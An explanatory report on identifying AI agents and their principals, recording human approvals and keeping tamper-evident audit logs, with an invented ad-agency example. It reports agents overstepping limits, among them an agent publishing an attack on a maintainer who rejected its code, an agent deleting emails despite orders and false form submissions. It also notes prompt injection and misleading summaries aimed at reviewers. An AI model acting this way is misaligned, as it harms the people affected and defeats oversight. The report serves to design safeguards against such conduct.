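Because Birch's agent uses Dana's token, a change history on X sorted by user would list the agent's work under Dana's name, alongside anything Dana did by hand. If Dana leaves and Birch switches the agent to a colleague's login, the history will look as if a new person took over, although the same agent did the work throughout.

One remedy is to give the agent its own identity. Kasselman and colleagues require each agent to have exactly one identifier, which stays the same for as long as the identity exists. The agent also needs short-lived credentials that prove it controls the identifier. The language model must never be able to access these credentials, so that a hidden instruction in a web page cannot make it reveal them. Kasselman and colleagues advise against the fixed keys that many programs use to log in, because such a key does not identify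 who is using it.

*Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026) builds on their framework for platforms that host many agents for each customer. The platform gives every agent an identifier and never reuses it. If Birch retired an agent in June and gave its identifier to a new one, someone reading the May records could easily blame the new agent for the old one's actions.

If Birch's agent had a separate identity, X's history would show the agent instead of Dana, but not whether it was working for Alder or another client. For that, X needs a token that identifies both parties. The sample token from Kühlewind and Birkholz contains the agent's identifier, a chain that starts with the user and ends with the agent, the service that may accept the token, the permission and the expiry time. In Alder's case, the chain could list Alder, Birch, Dana and the agent in order.

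### The case for authenticated delegation

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, argue that an outside service should be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent is acting for a specific human user, and that the agent has the permissions it needs. They object that current limits on agents are one-sided. Birch can instruct its agent to spend no more than 200 dollars a day, and its harness can block anything higher, but X can't see either limit. If the token included the limit, X could refuse a budget of 2,000 dollars even if Birch's own controls had failed.

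In one example, a doctor's agent logs in to a medical portal using basic credentials. The portal treats the agent as the doctor and opens all the patient's records, including a specialist's video assessment. The agent can process only text, so it bases its diagnosis on part of the evidence, and the doctor overlooks its standard warning that it did not use everything. If the agent's credentials had stated that it could process only text, the portal could have prompted a person to review the video.

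Their design extends OAuth 2.0, a common system for granting programs access to accounts, and OpenID Connect, which adds a way to verify who the user is. The user signs in to an identity provider and registers the agent there. The service can then check three tokens:

- an ID token, with information about the user
- an agent ID token, with the agent's identifier and, if wanted, its capabilities and limitations
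- a delegation token, which the user signs, with references to the other two, the agent's permissions, and an expiry date or a way to revoke it

Some limits are easier to put in a token than others. South and colleagues distinguish limits on resources, such as "only Alder's account", from limits on tasks, such as "place the approved ad". They would rely mainly on resource limits, because ordinary software can enforce a list of accounts but cannot reliably judge whether an ad is the approved one. A language model could translate a user's plain-language instruction into formal rules, which the user would check before the rules took effect.

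Birch would have to adapt the scheme, because it assumes that a human user delegates to the agent. The tokens would link the agent to Dana, or perhaps to Lee, but the principal is a company. Alder's name would have to appear in the delegation details or in a separate credential that Alder issues. The platforms would also have to accept these tokens, but X's connector currently works through an employee's login.

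A valid token also proves only that the agent had permission. Nian and colleagues note that working out who caused an outcome when several agents were involved is a separate and largely unsolved problem.

### How the drafts represent user, agent and service

Kühlewind and Birkholz call the principal the User, which can be a human or an organisation. They match each of their roles to one in OAuth. Kasselman and colleagues use similar roles, but in their draft a "system", such as a scheduled job, can take the user's place.

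| Kühlewind and Birkholz | OAuth | Kasselman and colleagues | Alder's ad |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Resource owner | User or system (optional) | Alder |
| Agent | Client | Workload with one identifier | Birch's agent |
| Service or tool | Resource server | Tool, service or resource | X |

Kühlewind and Birkholz expect the User to supply the prompt, the approval or a signed grant. One person booking a flight can supply all three. For Alder's ad, the User is a company, which can act only through people, so Dana writes the prompt and Lee gives the approval. Birch has to record Dana and Lee separately, because the User entry would identify only the company.

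Neither draft has a separate role for the operator. Kasselman and colleagues' identifiers include a trust domain, roughly the organisation whose systems issued the identifier, which may identify Birch. But if Birch rents its agent from a hosting company, the domain could be the hosting company's. In Carleton's draft, each customer of the hosting platform has its own issuer, so a signature from Birch's issuer would at least connect the agent to Birch.

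The "subject" in a log or token can also refer to different parties. In Zhao's sample logs, the subject is the human user and the agent has its own field. Kühlewind and Birkholz write that a human User is the subject of every token in a run, but the subject of their sample token is the agent. Anyone who combines logs from several suppliers should check what each one puts in this field.

### The agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh

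In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a change to matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the library, rejected the change, partly because the project requires a human to be involved in new code. The agent then published a blog post attacking him. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that the agent used a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun and appeared to run on OpenClaw, a program for running agents.

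The public could see which agent had acted but not who was behind it. Birch's agent has the opposite problem, since X has Dana's name but no sign of the agent. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh complained of "zero traceability" and pointed out that one person with a hundred such agents could harass thousands of people.

The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. Shambaugh published the operator's statement in a later post. The operator had set up the agent as a "social experiment", with its own accounts, and switched between several companies' models so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing. The agent's job was to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog about its work. The operator told it to answer comments without asking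 first, and denied having ordered the attack or read the post before it went up.

Shambaugh put the odds at 75 per cent that the agent wrote the post without the operator's direction, 20 per cent that the operator directed or approved it, and 5 per cent that a human was pretending to be an agent. In the first two cases the operator was also the principal, because the operator set the agent's task and ran it for no one else. In the third case there was no agent, and therefore no principal.

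Knowing the principal's name would therefore not show whether the operator ordered the attack. An investigator would need the messages between the operator and the agent, but Shambaugh had no logs of the agent's activity outside GitHub. The operator's statement is a poor substitute for those messages. In it, the operator wrote "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", apparently leaving out a "not".

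### The child and the company card

A father who gave his name only as Dave said his nine-year-old son spent $118,000 on YouTube ads in about three weeks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated father says his 9-year-old son spent $118,000 on YouTube ad campaigns*. Dave had saved his employer's credit card to his own Google account, which his son also used. He set up one promotion for about $20, explaining the steps aloud. His son then created more campaigns, and every payment went through because nobody had set a limit.

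The story may be untrue. Protos' *Mighty Mike and the scam-coded future* reported that Dave had shown no proof of the spending and had started selling merchandise, including T-shirts at nearly $100, to raise the money. GamesRadar's *9-year-old kid spends $118,000 on YouTube ads for Minecraft and Roblox videos* noted that another YouTuber had recorded one of the ads, but the recording does not show what the campaigns cost or who set them up.

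The case involves no AI agent, and Dave may have made it up, but it still tests the definition well. The son is the requester, Dave is the account holder, and Dave's employer is the payer. If an agent had placed the later ads, its principal would have been the son, because promoting his channel was his own project and neither Dave nor the employer had given him the task. Google's records would probably have pointed to Dave, and the card statement to the employer.

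The son had no authority to spend the money, but that does not change whose task it was. The problem would show up in the delegation records. The employer gave Dave a card, presumably for work, and Dave set up a single 20-dollar promotion. Neither authorized 118,000 dollars of ads for a child's channel.

The name in a principal field is therefore only a claim until evidence supports it. Someone who stole Dana's login could place ads for a fake shop and enter Alder as the principal. Birch should store a reference to Alder's delegation next to Alder's name, so that a reader can check whether Alder gave Birch the task.

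### One agent with two clients

Suppose Birch's agent also works for Cedar, an invented lamp shop. One afternoon, at Dana's request, it raises Alder's bid for ads aimed at people who have just moved house, then Cedar's bid for the same people. The agent, operator, requester and login are the same for both changes. Each increase may make the other client's ads more expensive, so both clients have reason to ask on whose behalf the agent acted and when.

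The account number is enough to separate these two bids, but it does not help if the agent makes an audience list from Alder's customer emails, stores it on Birch's own system and later uses it for Cedar. The list's records should show that the agent made it for Alder, so that its use in Cedar's campaign is easy to notice.

South and colleagues suggest separate credentials for separate contexts. In their example, an assistant has one credential for work and another for personal tasks, which lets a service stop it from using work documents to fill in personal forms. Birch could likewise give its agent one credential per client, valid only for that client's accounts and files. A mistake by the agent would then be less likely to put one client's data in another's ad, and an auditor could see from the credential which client the agent was working for.

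### A task nobody asked for

Suppose the agent finds that the oak-table ad is selling well and creates another ad that nobody requested, for Alder's oak chairs, at 100 dollars a day. Kasselman and colleagues allow for agents that act on their own behalf. This category is useful for controlling access because it identifies requests that no user delegated. In Zhao's worked example, permissions that an agent obtains when acting on its own behalf do not count as a person's approval.

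Naming the agent as the principal is not useful, because the agent cannot pay for the chair ad or compensate a customer. A better rule is to look for the most recent instruction from a person that covers the action. If Alder has told Birch to advertise whatever sells well, the chair ad is for Alder, and the requester field should say "none, standing instruction". If Alder's instruction covers only the table, Birch should record itself as the principal and note that the agent used Alder's account. This rule determines what goes in the record, not who has to pay for the ad.

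The same rule applies to the agent MJ Rathbun. Its operator had told it to schedule its own checks for new comments and respond to them, so it was acting on a standing instruction even though much of its work began without a new request.

### Should the principal's name be public?

Some people have good reason to keep their names out of such records. Someone who sells furniture from home may be hiding from a violent former partner, and an activist may use an agent to publish criticism of a government that jails its critics. If every listing and post had to carry the principal's name, these people would have to stop using agents or take a serious risk.

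But a record can identify the principal without making the name public. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest replacing the chain with a meaningless identifier when a request leaves an organisation, and keeping the key only on the originating side. X might then receive "client 4417", which only Birch could connect to Alder. Birch could also use a different number on each platform, so the platforms could not match the numbers. South and colleagues favour credentials that let a user disclose only the facts a service needs, such as that a verified person is behind the agent.

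These methods reduce the risk but do not remove it. A thief could steal Birch's list of names, or a court could order Birch to hand it over. Kühlewind and Birkholz warn that even records with pseudonyms can reveal that a piece of work took place, roughly how large it was, and how the parties were connected. The activist may be safer if nobody keeps the name at all, but then nobody can trace harmful posts by the same agent either. An ordinary advertiser such as Alder has much less to lose from being named, since its name is already on the shop, and some laws require whoever is behind an ad to be named publicly.

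The reply also assumes that someone other than the principal has a record of the principal's name. MJ Rathbun's operator ran the agent alone, so an operator's private list would not have helped Shambaugh. A platform that had verified the person behind the account could have passed on a complaint without revealing that person's identity. That might have been enough for Shambaugh. He found clues to the operator's location and demographic but did not publish them because he did not want to start a witch hunt.

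## Approval: who approves, what it covers and how it is recorded

An approval is a named person's decision to permit an action, or a defined set of actions, before it takes effect. The principal must have authorized that person to decide. Lee has this authority for Alder's ads, and Lee's decision appears in the record of the oak-table ad as approval A-311.

Other log entries can look like approvals. Dana's message to the agent is an instruction, and would be one even if Alder had forbidden the ad. If the agent's chat window asks whether to activate the campaign and Dana clicks "yes", the click is only a confirmation. If Lee looks at the ad the day after it goes live and likes it, that is a later review. It might catch a mistake, but Birch still had no permission on the first day.

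A grant is stronger evidence of an approval than any of these, because the agent's own software does not write it.

### The claim that a person approves every email

Zhao uses a case with invented records to show how much the difference between a confirmation and a grant can matter. In the case, a firm's agent reads, summarises and emails the documents in one folder. The firm states that "a person approves every external email".

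An auditor cannot check that sentence because it specifies no policy, period or records. Zhao narrows it to the claim that all emails with attachments that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026 complied with version 3 of a policy called P-7. Under P-7, the agent may send such an email only under a grant that a signed-in person has already approved. The grant must list the recipient and the attachment's fingerprint, and it may list several documents for the same recipient.

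The agent writes its own log, the firm's authorisation server logs grants, and a mail gateway logs every delivery to an outside address. Zhao also sets the rule for the verdict in advance. One proven violation contradicts the claim. To support it, the auditor needs evidence that the records captured every relevant email and that each email complied. Otherwise the claim is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record. Zhao then applies the rule to five states of the evidence.

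In **State A**, the auditor has only the agent's configuration, which includes an approval step and lets the agent email any domain. The auditor can't determine whether the claim is true, because the configuration doesn't record what the agent sent in March.

In **State B**, the records of one email match across all three logs. The server logged that a user called Alvarez approved the grant at 10:02:11, the agent logged the email three seconds later, and the gateway logged its delivery a second after that, with the same recipient and fingerprint. This email met P-7. The claim about March is not supported until the auditor has matched each of the other deliveries to a grant.

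In **State C**, the agent's log for an email to a press address contains a confirmation under Alvarez's account but no grant. The gateway delivered the email, and the server's complete log for the relevant period has no grant that covers it. This email contradicts the claim, however many others complied. Alvarez may well have intended to send it, but P-7 required a grant.

**State D.** For another email, the agent's log has no grant and no identifier linking the email to other records. The firm lost the server's log for that hour while moving its storage. The email is undecidable, and reporting a violation would be a mistake because the grant may have existed. The auditor reports the lost log as a separate record-keeping failure.

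In State E, the agent's log is signed and passes every check for tampering, but it lists three emails while the gateway shows four. The agent may have sent the fourth through a route that isn't logged, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. The sender can't be determined without another record.

The same test would apply if Birch told Alder that a person approves every ad. If the contract required a grant from Lee and the log contained only a click by Dana, Birch would be in state C.

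Even a perfect grant does not show what the approver understood, as Zhao acknowledges. In state B, Alvarez approved the grant three seconds before the agent sent the email, and none of the logs shows whether Alvarez had read the attachment. Birch could log both when the approval screen opened and when Lee decided, which would at least show how much time Lee had to review the request.

### What Lee's approval should cover

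"Lee approved the oak-table ad" is too vague to check, because the agent could change the link and still call it the oak-table ad. The approval should contain the effect-setting arguments themselves. Here is a version of A-311, invented like the rest of the example:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Approver | Lee, marketing manager at Alder, signed in under Lee's own account |
| Authority | Alder's advertising rules, version 3 |
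| Time (UTC) | 16 November 2026; screen opened 11:36, approved 11:40 |
| Action | Create and activate one campaign on X, in Alder's account |
| Text | "Solid oak table, 900 dollars plus delivery." |
| Image | Stored copy and fingerprint |
| Link | Full address of Alder's oak-table page; stored copy of the page |
| Audience | United States; no customer lists |
| Budget | At most 200 dollars a day and 9,200 dollars in total |
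| Expiry | Activate by 18:00 on 16 November; stop by 31 December |
| Changes by the platform | None allowed |
| Issued and logged by | Alder's approval system, which Birch's agent cannot change |
| Does not show | Whether Lee checked the price against Alder's product data |

The last line follows a suggestion in *Record Sufficiency* (2026), which calls for an explicit statement of what a record does not establish.

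Birch's software should compare this record with the values it reads back from X just before activation. The text, image and link must match exactly. The budget is a maximum, so 180 dollars a day is allowed but 201 is not. Alder should require a new approval for any change of audience, even a narrower one. Showing the ad only in Texas seems harmless if Lee approved the whole country, but an agent could also narrow the audience by age and exclude older buyers.

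An approval also needs an enforced expiry date. Alder's contract with Birch ends on 31 December, but the campaign on X has no end date. If nobody paused it, the ad would keep costing 200 dollars a day after Lee's approval had expired. Birch should set the campaign on X to end on 31 December.

Some products tie an approval to specific content. According to AdCrunch's *campaign plan approve*, documentation for a tool that plans ad campaigns, an approval cites the revision that the approver read. But the approval also validates every draft item in the plan, including any that a colleague is still writing, and the software accepts half-written plans and plans with no spending limit. Tying an approval to a specific revision therefore helps only if the content is complete enough for someone to judge.

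The IETF draft *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026) proposes a receipt showing that a named person approved one exact action before it ran. The draft contrasts this with existing tokens that prove which program made a request or that a machine is trustworthy. Birch could have both kinds of token and still lack evidence that Lee approved the ad.

### When the platform changes an approved ad

Platforms now edit ads with their own AI tools, so Birch can send X or Meta exactly what Lee approved and the published ad can still be different. One bookstore complained to Meta after it applied its AI tools to ads whose advertisers had not meant to use them. Meta's support staff called it a one-off error and logged a refund request, according to *제품·모델 멋대로 바꾸는 메타 AI 광고 도구* by the South Korean broadcaster SBS News, which relayed a Business Insider investigation. In another company's ad, the tools turned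 a one-piece nightdress into a shirt and trousers.

Other advertisers described similar problems. AdExchanger's *Meta's Slop Problem; What's A Media Buyer To Do?* mentions an ad for the outdoor retailer REI that showed a bicycle with two handlebars. Marketing Brew's *Meta's AI push has made its way into ad creative* (2026) reports that the clothing brand Snag Tights found Meta's tools had altered its ads without its knowledge, and that the agency Formada Social said the AI features came back on after it had disabled them. A Meta spokesperson replied that advertisers can opt out of the AI tests in their account settings at any time. In November, *Meta's AI ads included unapproved discounts* (Hutchinson, 2026) described reports that the tools had offered customers discounts even where the advertiser had turned promotions off.

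These are mostly complaints by individual advertisers, so they do not show how often the tools change an ad. But one invented discount could be expensive for Alder, and Meta's terms have made advertisers solely responsible for the AI edits since 30 October (Rijo, 2026, *Meta makes advertisers solely responsible for its AI ad edits*).

Birch should record the platform's AI settings when it activates an ad, then check the published version and check it again while the ad is running. If Meta has changed the picture of the table, Birch should treat the result as a new, unapproved ad and pause it until Lee has seen it.

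### Choosing the approver

The approver should have authority from the principal. Dana's manager at Birch can check the agency's work, but cannot commit Alder's money unless Alder has delegated that power. If Lee goes on holiday, Alder should name a deputy and record the dates they cover. If the deputy used Lee's login instead, the records would falsely show Lee as the approver.

The approver also has to know the product. Someone in Alder's finance department can tell whether 200 dollars a day fits the budget, but may not notice that the table in the picture is pine.

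The approver should also see the ad itself. An agent's summary could leave out the one detail that is wrong, and a hidden instruction on a web page could cause this omission. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks that use harmless-looking summaries to get past human reviewers. Ordinary software should build Lee's approval screen directly from the values in the tool calls and show the picture, the working link and the budget in dollars.

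Showing an approver the raw tool call is not much better than showing a summary. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 incident reports about agents that handle files, and links 31 of them to prompts that showed a command but not its effect on the files. Similarly, if a prompt showed Lee a daily budget of 200,000,000, Lee would not know how much money that meant.

The person who set the task should not approve the result. Dana wants the ad to go live and knows what the request meant, so Dana is likely to read the ad as saying what Dana had in mind. For similar reasons, companies have one person make a payment and another approve it. If a sole trader has nobody else to ask, the record should show that the same person set the task and approved the result.

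A second agent can check the first one's work, but it has no authority to spend Alder's money. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Telling an Ad Agent to Stay on Budget Is Not a Control* that the second agent may also misread the brief in the same way as the first. Birch should find out which errors the second agent is supposed to catch, then test whether it catches them.

### Instructions that did not stop an agent

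An instruction such as "ask Lee before activating anything" works only as long as the model follows it. The AI safety researcher Summer Yue told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to, according to a summary of the case in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). Her instruction had not removed the agent's technical ability to delete emails.

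An instruction can also fail because nobody anticipated the action. At Meta, an internal agent posted on a company forum without being asked. In Alder's case, a request to draft a reply to a customer should not count as permission to post it.

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic disclosed several incidents involving its own models. During an automated test on randomly selected websites, one model submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police. Its instructions prohibited creating accounts or submitting anything destructive but did not explicitly rule out submitting forms, according to Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026). Anthropic's agents also submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department, according to The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*,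 which cited Bloomberg.

The agents may have disobeyed an explicit instruction in at least one case. Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules*, wrote that they submitted a federal form after being told not to. Cross doesn't describe the form or give the wording of the instruction, so the murder tip is better documented. More precise instructions might have prevented the tip, but they would not stop an agent that disregards them.

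The tip did little harm because the police flagged it as spam. The model submitted it on 18 July, but Anthropic did not discover it until 28 September, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). Anthropic then switched off internet access in all its internal testing until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour. This prevented models from submitting online forms, however they interpreted their instructions.

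### What agencies promise and what their systems enforce

Advertising agencies often say that a person signs off on what their agents do. Brinsa reported that Elizabeth Harden of WPP Media said on a panel that humans should be in the loop for every task. According to Digiday's *'Humans at the helm, agents in the loop'*, WPP's buying agent needs explicit human sign-off to make financial commitments or activate a campaign. The agency executives in Digiday's *Media Buying Briefing* went further and agreed that agents should not be involved when buyers and sellers make a deal.

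Brinsa tests such statements by asking whether the campaign can go live before the human approves it. If it can, the approval step depends on everyone remembering to follow it. The system should block a campaign from going live until an authorised person has accepted its actual configuration, and should require new approval after any material change.

AdCrunch's *campaign plans* describes approval as "a gate on the plan, not a lock on the ad account" and warns that its Meta tools will create ads from a line that nobody has validated, so the agent or its user has to check. An agency using this product could truthfully say that its process includes human approval, even though the software would let an unapproved ad through.

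Alder's ad has the same weakness if Birch's agent holds Dana's token, because X will accept an activation call with or without Lee's approval. Birch could move the token to a separate gateway, a program that passes on a call only if it matches a valid grant. The agent then could not reach X on its own if Birch also blocked X's second connector. On Meta, Birch could use the platform's own approval rules.

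Alder can ask Birch to demonstrate the gate in a test account. Birch would try to activate an unapproved ad, an ad whose link differs from the approved one, and an ad whose approval has expired. If any of these goes live, the gate does not work.

### Pending approvals in the Ad Context Protocol

Birch may also buy advertising space directly from publishers, such as a home-decorating site. The Ad Context Protocol (AdCP) is an open standard that lets a buyer's agent do this by exchanging messages with a seller's agent. PPC Land's *Ad Context Protocol AdCP launches for advertising automation* explains that the buyer's agent uses the "get_products" task to find out what is for sale and the "create_media_buy" task to order a campaign with a budget and dates.

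A seller's reply to an order can take seconds or days, which leaves time for a person to decide, according to Digiday. AdTech Explained's *Making the Case for Agentic AI Media Buying* follows one order from the ad-technology company Scope3's buying agent to a seller's agent made by Swivel. The proposal waits in Swivel's interface until a person reviews it. Once that person approves, Swivel creates the campaign in the publisher's ad server.

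That person works for the seller, so the approval doesn't show whether Lee agreed to the purchase. The status names make this easy to miss. In Scope3's *media buy*, an older guide, "pending_approval" means the order is waiting for the publisher. Prebid's *create_media_buy*, which documents an open-source implementation, uses "pending_activation" for an order that needs manual approval, but also for one that lacks approved ad material or has a future start date. The order becomes active automatically once all the conditions are met. If Birch's log shows that an order went from pending to active, an auditor cannot infer that anyone at Alder approved it.

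AdCP has a separate, experimental system for the buyer's own approval. According to AdCP's governance documentation, it works as follows:

1. The buyer registers a plan with a total budget, the types of media it may use and the policies that apply. Every change to the plan gets a new version number.
2. Before buying, the buyer's agent sends the proposed order to a governance agent, which checks it against a specific version of the plan.
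3. The seller must run its own check with the governance agent before carrying out the order, so it does not have to take the buyer's word for the result.
4. The buyer reports the outcome, and the governance agent updates the remaining budget and the audit log.

The governance agent can return "approved" or "denied", or set conditions. Software published for AdCP also includes a fourth status, "escalated", which halts the order until a person reviews it. The governance documentation does not list this status, so Birch should record which version it uses.

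Software sets the "approved" status. A person reviews each order only if the plan has the setting "human_review_required", which the buyer can turn on and some policies turn on automatically. Otherwise, the human decision is the one Alder made when it accepted the plan.

The seller can keep a short proof of the check, containing the result, the policies applied, a reference number and a fingerprint of the plan. Anyone who has the plan can recompute the fingerprint to confirm that nobody changed the plan after the check. The proof does not name the person who accepted the plan, so Birch needs to keep Lee's grant with it.

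### How carefully people check what they approve

All of this assumes that approvers look at what they approve, which is doubtful for two reasons. People who see many requests start approving them without reading them (approval fatigue), and people trust a machine's output more than they should (automation bias).

The largest recent measurements come from programming. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approve 97 per cent of permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone does not prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore had an outside firm run sessions with 1,053 paid testers and replace one request in each session with an obviously dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about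 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

An automated check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Anthropic published the figures to justify making that check the default, and the testers were not working on their own projects, where they might have been more careful. The result may also not carry over to advertising. Software can detect a command that deletes a database without any information about the company, but it needs Alder's product data to detect that an ad lists a 900-dollar table at 90 dollars.

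In Yan's experiment, which is closer to ordinary office work, 113 participants from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of emails, travel and purchases. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, including a public post that the user was travelling. One group approved every action separately. In a second group, a model let some actions through and referred the rest to the participant. The third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four types of action.

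| Group | Unrequested actions blocked | Approved the public post when asked |
|---|---|---|
| Separate approval | 60% | 7 of 34 |
| Model review | 54% | 13 of 44 |
| Standing rules | 40% | 15 of 31 |

Standing rules did worst, but this seems to be weak evidence against replacing individual approvals with rules, because participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which only postponed the decision. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, participants approved 133 at the time. The "never" rules blocked all 31 of the actions they covered.

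The experiment does not show why people with rules approved more requests. Yan added participants to the rules group after the initial random assignment, and the difference between this group and the model-review group was not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Participants in all three groups reported similar control, so an approver's sense of control is poor evidence that the approvals work.

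*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reports that software practitioners said they too clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped the review under time pressure. Birch's software therefore shouldn't treat 50 quick approvals as a sign that Lee wants the 51st ad to run without approval.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires with each request, and finds that referring more actions to the reviewer can let more harmful ones through. The result is not based on observing people, but it fits the decline that Anthropic measured.

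Zhao proposes asking for fewer approvals, each with a clearly defined scope. A person can approve a batch once, and an auditor can still check each action against that approval. Anthropic's data offer some support: users rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presented but only 3 per cent of individual requests. This shows that the same users are willing to say no when they see a whole plan, but it does not prove that they review plans better, since plans may contain more to object to.

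Alder could measure Lee's attention much as Anthropic did. Every few weeks, the approval system could send Lee a test ad with a wrong price or link and never publish it. If Lee approves it, Alder should send Lee fewer requests or improve the screen before relying on more approvals.

### Each item, a batch or a standing rule

With separate approvals, Lee sees every ad before it runs. This is manageable for three ads a week, but not for hundreds of bid changes a day.

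A batch approval covers a fixed list of ads. Birch might prepare four texts and three pictures for the oak table, which makes 12 possible ads. Lee should see all 12, because a text and a picture that are each accurate can mislead together, as when "solid oak" appears next to a picture of the pine version. The grant lists the fingerprint of each ad, and any other ad needs a new approval.

A standing rule covers actions that nobody has seen yet, so its limits have to stop the bad ones. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common order for applying such rules. The software first blocks anything on a list of forbidden actions, then permits anything on a list of low-risk ones, and sends the rest to a person. The lists depend on whether someone can undo the action and how much damage it could do. Alder might forbid any price below 800 dollars for the table,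 which would stop the 90-dollar listing even if Lee was too tired to notice it.

For Alder, the division might look like this:

| Change | Main risk | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| New link | Buyers land on a page that Lee has not seen, or on a scammer's | Lee, for each link |
| Regulated product, such as a loan to pay for the table | The wording or audience may break the law | Lee and a compliance specialist, for each ad |
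| New audience | The agent may misuse customer data or exclude a group unfairly | Lee, for each audience or a fixed list |
| Larger budget | Alder may lose money quickly | Lee up to 1,000 dollars a day; two people above that |
| Small bid change | Alder pays slightly too much for a short time | Standing rule, with a ceiling |

The ceiling in the last row is essential. If the rule only limits increases to 10 per cent a day, the agent can nearly double a bid in a week without breaking it. The rule should also cap the bid itself and keep total spending within the budget Lee approved.

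Standing approvals should also expire. Fabric's *Governance and delegated control*, documentation for software that sends sales messages, limits a standing approval to 31 days and to a particular offer and set of recipients. The software ties the approval to the fingerprint of one revision and checks the recipient again just before it commits to sending. It also records when a campaign allows delegated approval; ordinary campaigns are labelled "human_required".

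Birch's log needs the same distinction. When the agent raises a bid under a standing rule, the approver field should read "none for this action", followed by the rule's number and version, the person who approved the rule and the date. Entering Lee's name alone would suggest that Lee had looked at the bid. If a model reviewed the action, the log should also include the model's version, its input and its verdict.

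When nobody approved an action and no rule covered it, the entry should read "none found", and Birch should investigate the action as an exception. If Lee later decides that the ad can stay up, that decision gets a new record with its own date. If Lee never answers a request, the software should log the lack of a reply and leave the ad paused.

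## Whether the records are true and complete

Birch writes most of the records described so far, and in a dispute with Alder it would have a reason to make them look good. Even if Birch is honest, its logging software may be faulty. Anyone who relies on the log therefore needs to know whether it has integrity (nobody has changed the entries since the software wrote them) and completeness (every relevant action has an entry). A log can have one without the other. In Zhao's email case, the agent's signed log passed every check for tampering but had no entry for an email that the mail gateway had delivered.

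An entry can also be false when it is first written. If the agent sends a budget of 2,000 dollars but the harness logs 200, the log can mislead Alder even if it has an entry for every action and no one has altered it.

### Detecting changes to old entries

Nian and colleagues grade a log's integrity on four levels: no protection, append-only, hash-chained and signed. Append-only storage lets an agent add entries to its log but prevents it from deleting or reordering old ones. But an administrator at Birch may be able to turn this protection off, and Alder cannot tell from an exported file how Birch stored the original.

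A hash chain puts the evidence of tampering into the file itself. Each entry contains the fingerprint of the entry before it, so its own fingerprint depends on everything that came earlier. Here is an invented chain, with the fingerprints cut from the usual 64 characters to three:

| Entry | Content | Previous fingerprint | Own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Create campaign C-5501 | None | 7a1 |
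| 2 | Set daily limit to 200 dollars | 7a1 | c94 |
| 3 | Activate campaign C-5501 | c94 | 2e8 |

If someone changes the limit in entry 2 to 2,000 dollars, the fingerprint of entry 2 becomes, say, f30. Entry 3 still contains c94, so a program that recomputes the chain finds the mismatch. It would also find one if someone removed entry 2. But if someone removes entry 3, the first two entries still fit together, so the program finds nothing wrong.

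Anyone who can rewrite the whole log can also rebuild the chain. Birch could change entry 2, put f30 into entry 3 and compute a new fingerprint for entry 3, and the altered log would pass verification.

A digital signature prevents anyone except Birch from passing off a rebuilt chain as the original. The logging software computes the signature with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. An intruder without the private key cannot sign a rebuilt chain, and Alder cannot edit its own copy and blame Birch. But Birch can rebuild the chain and sign it again, so a signature does little for a client who distrusts the signer, even though "signed" is the top level on Nian and colleagues' scale.

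To guard against tampering by Birch, another party has to hold a checkpoint, which is a copy of the chain's latest fingerprint. If Birch sends Alder the value 2e8 that evening and later alters any of the three entries or removes entry 3, its chain will no longer produce 2e8. The checkpoint doesn't reveal the entries' content, so Birch could instead send it to a public timestamping service. Birch can still change anything it has logged since the last checkpoint without detection.

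| What happens to the log | Chain alone | Chain and signature | Chain, signature and checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| An intruder edits an entry and leaves the rest alone | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| An intruder edits an entry and rebuilds the chain | Missed | Detected | Detected |
| Birch edits an entry, rebuilds the chain and signs again | Missed | Missed | Detected if the entry is older than the checkpoint |
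| Someone removes the latest entries | Missed | Missed | Detected if they are older than the checkpoint |
| The harness never writes an entry | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| The harness writes a false entry | Missed | Missed | Missed |

### Deleting personal data without breaking the chain

A company may need to delete customers' email addresses from a chained log. If Birch had put an address directly into entry 2, it could delete the entry's content and keep only the fingerprint c94. Entry 3 would still match that fingerprint, but Birch would lose everything else in entry 2.

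A better design keeps personal data out of the chain. For each recipient of a mailing, Birch's software generates a long random number, combines it with the address and puts only the fingerprint of the combination into the chained entry. It keeps the address and the random number in a separate store. An auditor can recompute the fingerprint from the store to confirm that the address is the original one.

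When a customer's data must be erased, Birch deletes the address and the random number from the store. The chained entry stays unchanged, so the chain and its checkpoints still verify. If the fingerprints were made from addresses alone, a thief could compute them for a million known addresses and look for matches in the log.

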